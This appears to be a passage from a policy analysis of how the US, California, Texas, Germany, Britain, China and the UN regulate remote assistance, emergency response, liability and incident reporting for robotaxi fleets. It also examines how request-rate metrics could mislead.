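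An emergency drill could measure how long cars wait for a support centre's answer and how many of the answers are wrong, which the audit summary leaves out. Smart Cities Dive reported that, before the power cut, the law professor Matthew Wansley had co-written a paper proposing that robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. A company could send its support centres several hundred requests from simulated cars about dark traffic lights at once, then close one centre halfway through.

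## What do regulators require?

Since April 2026, a company applying to run driverless cars in California has had to describe how it tests its emergency plans, for instance with simulations or dry runs. The state does not prescribe the test, so a company can comply without testing its support centre with a surge of simulated requests. Much of the law on remote help similarly requires companies to explain their arrangements but sets few limits on them.

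| Jurisdiction | Who may help remotely | Time limit for a reply | Staff per car | Reports of remote help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No rule | None | No rule | Only if there is a crash |
| California | Assistants with a driving licence and training; remote drivers with a state permit | 30 seconds for emergency officials, none for cars | No fixed number | Only for some stuck cars |
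| Texas | A specialist whom emergency crews can reach | None in the statute | None in the statute | None in the statute |
| Germany | Technical supervisors with a technical qualification | "Immediately" for some duties | No fixed number | Stored, and the regulator can demand them |
| United Kingdom | Staff of a licensed operator | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| China | Remote safety operators | Varies by city | One per three cars in 2023 guidance, since loosened | Varies by city |

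### Federal rules in the United States

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, oversees how vehicles are built and whether they have defects, while the states license drivers. Neither role clearly covers remote operators, and no federal rule sets their qualifications, where they work or how quickly they must reply.

A standing NHTSA order from 2021, amended in June 2025, requires companies to report serious crashes within five days and most lesser ones monthly. The data doesn't include requests for help that end without a crash, however long the car blocked the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also complained that there is no clear standard for which incidents companies must report, according to ABC News. California has copied the order into its own rules and will keep applying the June 2025 version even if NHTSA withdraws it.

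Most federal vehicle standards are written for cars with human drivers. Zoox therefore needed NHTSA's approval before it could charge for rides in a car without a steering wheel. It received that approval on 30 July 2026 but still needed state and local permission. Peter Kurdock of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that the company had offered "no data behind the promises". In June NHTSA had also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, and that proposal was still pending when the agency approved Zoox.

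Senator Markey's office (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate how companies use remote assistance. Markey also promised a bill with standards for remote operators' location, qualifications and network delay, and "robust reporting requirements". NHTSA has since addressed the cars' behavior in its July letter about emergency scenes and its November inquiry into Waymo's school-bus recall, but neither sets rules for remote operators.

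The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a rival bill in Congress, is meant to speed up deployment by setting federal safety standards and strengthening NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The two bills could in principle coexist, since a federal safety standard could cover remote staff. They are more likely to conflict over whether detailed rules for those staff should come before or after companies are allowed to expand.

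### Remote staff in California

California has the most detailed rules in the United States. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026. According to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026), they are the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the duties of remote staff, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same duties to commercial services.

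In California, anyone who drives a car remotely needs an individual state permit. Applicants must have held a driving licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured someone. They must also have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. Tesla's remote staff in Texas don't need this permit, but they would if the company drove cars remotely in California.

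In California, a remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and the company's own training and certification for each type of request. The DMV first proposed permits for assistants too, but in its *Final Statement of Reasons* it accepted the industry's argument that assistants do not perform the driving task, and added that permits would be a burden because these workers change jobs often. Companies must record where each assistant's licence was issued, but the rules do not require assistants to hold an American licence or work in the United States. Waymo's agents in the Philippines therefore appear to qualify.

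California's rules blur the line between remote driving and remote assistance as much as the SAE standard they copy does. They define a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, and they list recognising and classifying objects as part of that task. Under a literal reading, an agent who tells a car that a school bus has its signals off is a remote driver and needs a permit. The DMV plainly did not intend this, since it described assistants as giving guidance while the vehicle keeps control. But the text could support Koopman's argument that such an agent is driving.

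California requires a company to explain how it determines the number of assistants it needs at a given time, but sets no minimum. When the company applies for a permit or for certain changes to one, it must also describe what triggers a request, how long replies take, and the average and maximum network delay. Companies may ask the DMV to keep commercially sensitive parts confidential, so the DMV may obtain some of the figures that Markey could not get, but the public may never see them.

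### Which stuck cars count

Companies testing driverless cars in California must file a monthly report on each "vehicle immobilization". They must state where the car stopped, for how long, and what staff tried before someone moved it. They must also state whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks, and whether another of the company's cars was stuck within 50 metres. Data on nearby stuck cars would help show whether robotaxis are jamming one another, as Smith suspected after the San Francisco power cut.

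The definition of an immobilisation leaves out most of the stops that annoyed people in San Francisco. It covers only stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to fetch the car or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 40 minutes for an agent's answer and then drives off is not counted. Fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the power cut would have counted, because in all the others the car eventually drove on by itself. The Public Utilities Commission's count of stoppage events is therefore a much fuller record of blocked streets.

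The form adds some confusion because its list of ways to clear a stuck car includes a command from a remote assistant. Companies that follow the form may report stops that companies following the definition leave out.

### Thirty seconds for a fire officer

California is strictest about emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit have had to certify that staff who can see the car's situation will answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes for an answer. An official standing beside the car must also be able to reach these staff within 30 seconds through a voice link.

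The rules don't limit how long a company can take to answer its cars. In the next power cut, it could meet the 30-second target by moving agents from the cars' queue to the telephones, which would leave more cars waiting at junctions where the traffic lights are out. A limit on how long a car may stand in a traffic lane waiting for an answer would remove that incentive.

Police in California can also now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The rule sets no fine, so the notice is mainly useful as evidence written by the police rather than the company.

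Texas took a lighter approach. Since 2026, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, has required companies to get state authorisation before they run commercial vehicles with nobody on board. They must give the state a plan that explains how emergency crews can reach a support specialist, recognise whether the automated driving system (ADS) is on, and remove the vehicle from the road. The state can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas bars its cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin, where a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in March, depends on the state to enforce the plans.

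### California's freeway orders

The new rules let the DMV restrict where, when and in what weather a company's cars may drive, without suspending the whole service. The DMV used that power against Waymo in November, after the company's cars had repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes.

Accounts differ on how voluntary the first restriction, in May, was. Waymo said it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations", according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The DMV later wrote of "prior restrictions". Both descriptions may be fair, since a company that expects an order has good reason to act first. Waymo began bringing back freeway rides in late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

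The second restriction is clearer. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, according to Potter. The department announced the change six days later in an email quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and the car that tried to pass a police traffic break.

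By law, the DMV can declare an "imminent hazard" only when it finds a substantial likelihood that someone may be severely injured if it waits until it has finished investigating. That finding let it restrict Waymo without the 30 days' notice otherwise required. Waymo had five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV would then have to hold within 21 days, but the restriction would stay in force in the meantime.

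Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, but the definition doesn't require an injury. A robotaxi driving at speed into a lane where people are working on foot seems to fit it well. Waymo has an impressive overall safety record, reporting 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to Sataua. But we can learn little from that average about how its cars behave in one uncommon situation on one type of road.

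Sataua reported that the restriction will last until Waymo shows regulators that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The rules require data on how the company has corrected the problem but don't set a standard for those data to meet. A standard would help because, as with checks on remote agents' answers, a short run of good results proves little. Waymo's cars would have to drive through about 3,000 freeway work zones without an error to show an error rate below one in 1,000.

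The DMV may also immediately suspend cars whose automated driving system is under an open federal recall. Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes, for example, had no final remedy when the company filed it. This power gives companies a reason to delay reporting a defect until the repair is ready, because reporting it promptly puts their permits at risk.

### Germany's technical supervisor

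Germany added remote assistance to its traffic law in 2021, years before it had any large robotaxi fleet. A vehicle without a driver must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off its automated driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid line. German law sets out roughly what must happen:

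1. The vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition, because it cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor assesses the situation and approves a manoeuvre if it would not endanger anyone.
4. The vehicle checks the manoeuvre again and refuses to carry it out if it would put people at risk.

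This procedure is close to how Motional says its cars work. It is also clearer than California's approach about who is responsible for the judgement, because the supervisor has a legal duty to assess the manoeuvre, not just to answer a question. It would not necessarily have prevented the error in Austin, since a supervisor who misreads a school bus can still approve the wrong manoeuvre.

The 2022 implementing ordinance required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. An engineer may understand the vehicle's limits better than most people, but reading a street scene quickly is a different skill. California's training for each type of request seems better suited to the job.

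Germany regulates remote driving separately from autonomous driving. An ordinance in force since 1 December 2025 allows remote driving for a five-year trial period in areas the authorities have approved. The person at the remote controls is legally the driver, with a driver's duties. A company that combined remote and autonomous driving, as Tesla does, would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

German law also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data whenever a technical supervisor intervenes. The federal vehicle authority can demand this data and use it to check a count of interventions, but the requirement does not produce a public count.

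### Britain, China and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duties on companies. One company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. The same company can do both jobs. Ministers planned to allow pilot services under separate permits from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The authorities must consult the emergency services likely to be affected before they grant a pilot permit.

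The Act leaves matters such as staffing and training to later regulations, but makes it an offence for companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information. A British regulator that asked how often cars need help would therefore be in a stronger position than Markey, whose questions the companies could decline to answer.

China relies on permits for each city and on national guidance. After the Wuhan stoppage, it quickly paused new permits. The pause applied nationwide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, so it also held back companies whose cars had nothing to do with the failure. It was over by late July. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reported that a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles was going through the approval process in July. A national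 standard could give cities a common minimum.

A United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case, show that it manages safety properly and report on its vehicles once they are in use. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them. They deal with the vehicle, so each country still decides who may work in a support centre and who pays for a crash.

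### Who pays for bad advice?

If a remote agent wrongly tells a robotaxi that it may pass a school bus and the car injures a child, the family can be compensated in Germany and Britain without first proving whether the agent or the software made the mistake. In Germany the vehicle's keeper must pay even if nobody was at fault, up to €10 million for injuries in an accident with an autonomous vehicle, which is double the usual limit. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. In Britain the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

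American states mostly leave liability for crashes to ordinary injury law. California requires companies that test cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, but this does not settle who was at fault. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, but this does not settle whom to sue after a crash. A victim's family would probably sue the robotaxi company, which runs the car and employs or hires the remote agent. The family would then need the company's logs, and the two sides could argue at length over whether the car or the agent caused the crash.

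Shenzhen's 2022 rules make the owner or manager of a driverless car pay first, then let that party claim against the manufacturer. The distinction between owner and manufacturer matters little for a company that builds, owns and runs its own fleet.

### Should remote operators work overseas?

Representative Buddy Carter's office (2026) asked the US transport secretary in February to investigate companies that use remote staff abroad. Carter argued that they may not know American signs and traffic laws, are outside American jurisdiction and might have access to recordings of passengers' conversations. The point about jurisdiction is serious, because after a crash an American investigator can compel a witness in Michigan to testify much more easily than one in Manila. But Carter's one example, a fatal lorry crash in California, involved a driver in the cab, so it has little to do with remote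 assistance.

Waymo argues that the car does the driving and that agents abroad learn the local road rules. Late evening in California is also daytime in the Philippines, so staff there can cover those hours on a day shift, when they are likely to be more alert than on a night shift.

A sudden ban on overseas agents could itself be risky. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. If that was also true of the 70 on duty in February, a ban would have left about 35. They might have coped on a quiet day, but in a power cut, requests from cars would have started to queue much sooner than with all 70.

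The dispute is mainly about whether agents abroad make more mistakes, and Waymo could settle much of it by publishing error rates for each site. If a regulator can't get those figures, it could require every agent, wherever they work, to pass a test on the rules of the state where the cars they help operate. It could also require Waymo to make any agent available as a witness. These requirements would answer most of Carter's objections without forcing Waymo to close a support centre.

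### Should the law fix the number of staff?

China's transport ministry issued guidance in December 2023 that called for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. A fixed ratio like this is easy to write and to check. Supporters can also point to San Francisco, where the company itself decided how many agents were enough and the city bore the consequences of its mistake.

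The objection to requiring one person for every three cars is the cost. Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 cars in February, about 14 times as many as it had. Most would have had almost nothing to do, and bored people are poor at staying alert. A company whose cars needed help once a day would also have to hire as many people, for the same number of cars, as one whose cars needed help every mile.

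The Chinese ratio of one per three is still defensible as preparation for a disaster. In the earlier example of a power cut, one agent could support only four cars. A fleet staffed for an ordinary morning would have had too few agents, but the Chinese ratio would have provided just about enough.

A limit on waiting times would achieve the same aim more cheaply. A regulator could require, say, that 95% of cars stopped in a traffic lane get an answer within 30 seconds, including during an unannounced drill. The company could meet the limit by hiring more agents, sending fewer cars out in a storm or removing unnecessary questions. The regulator would also have to check a sample of the answers, because agents can reply faster by looking less carefully.

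### Should companies publish how often their cars ask for help?

Markey wants companies to report how often people intervene, so that the public can judge their claims. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that companies would earn more trust by being open about the "human components behind the scenes", because people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits. The companies reply that the figures are trade secrets and would mislead people because each company counts interventions differently.

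California's experience gives the second argument some support. For years the state made companies report every time a test car left automated mode, which it called a "disengagement". The last annual release under the old rules, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covered more than 9 million test miles. Journalists and investors often used the figures to rank companies. But the count included routine and precautionary takeovers, so a company could improve its score by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in. The DMV has dropped the measure because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

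The replacement covers only takeovers that respond to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that stops the ADS from driving reliably. This no longer penalizes cautious takeovers, but it gives companies more room to interpret what they must report. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses in 2025, the software was following its own ranking of priorities. A test driver who braked to prevent that might reasonably conclude that nothing had malfunctioned, and the takeover would go unreported.

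Ranking fleets by how often they request remote help would bring back the old problem in a worse form, because there is no safety driver in the car to catch mistakes. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 scenes a month that its software is unsure about and that, as in the earlier example of when to ask, the software is wrong 2% of the time if it acts alone and 0.5% if it asks first.

| Share of doubtful scenes in which the car asks | Requests | Errors |
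|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 50 |
| Half | 5,000 | 125 |
| One in ten | 1,000 | 185 |

Ranking fleets by requests would put the third fleet at the top, although it makes nearly four times as many errors as the first fleet. The company could get there without cheating, by letting the car act under slightly more uncertainty with each software release and reporting steady progress. In practice, errors might rise less at first, since a well-designed car would drop its least useful requests before the others. But the company would still have an incentive to cut requests after those were gone.

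Counting stuck cars has a similar flaw. A robotaxi that edges through a dark junction without waiting for confirmation will be counted as stuck less often than one that waits, whether or not it was right to go.

None of this justifies secrecy. A city planning for a power cut needs to know how many of its robotaxis will stop and request help, even if that number is useless for ranking companies by safety. The request rate should be published alongside a count of errors in scenes where the car did not request help. Companies can't produce that count from their request logs, so an auditor would have to start from the scenes, for example by randomly sampling the stopped school buses, closed lanes and dark traffic signals that a fleet had met, then checking what each car did and whether it had requested help.

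California has made a small start by requiring companies that test autonomous cars to report hard braking on faster roads, along with the type of object that triggered it. Companies can answer "no recognized object", which could reveal software that reacts to things that aren't there. But the reports won't include cases where a car fails to brake when it should, such as when it drives past a school bus it should have stopped for.
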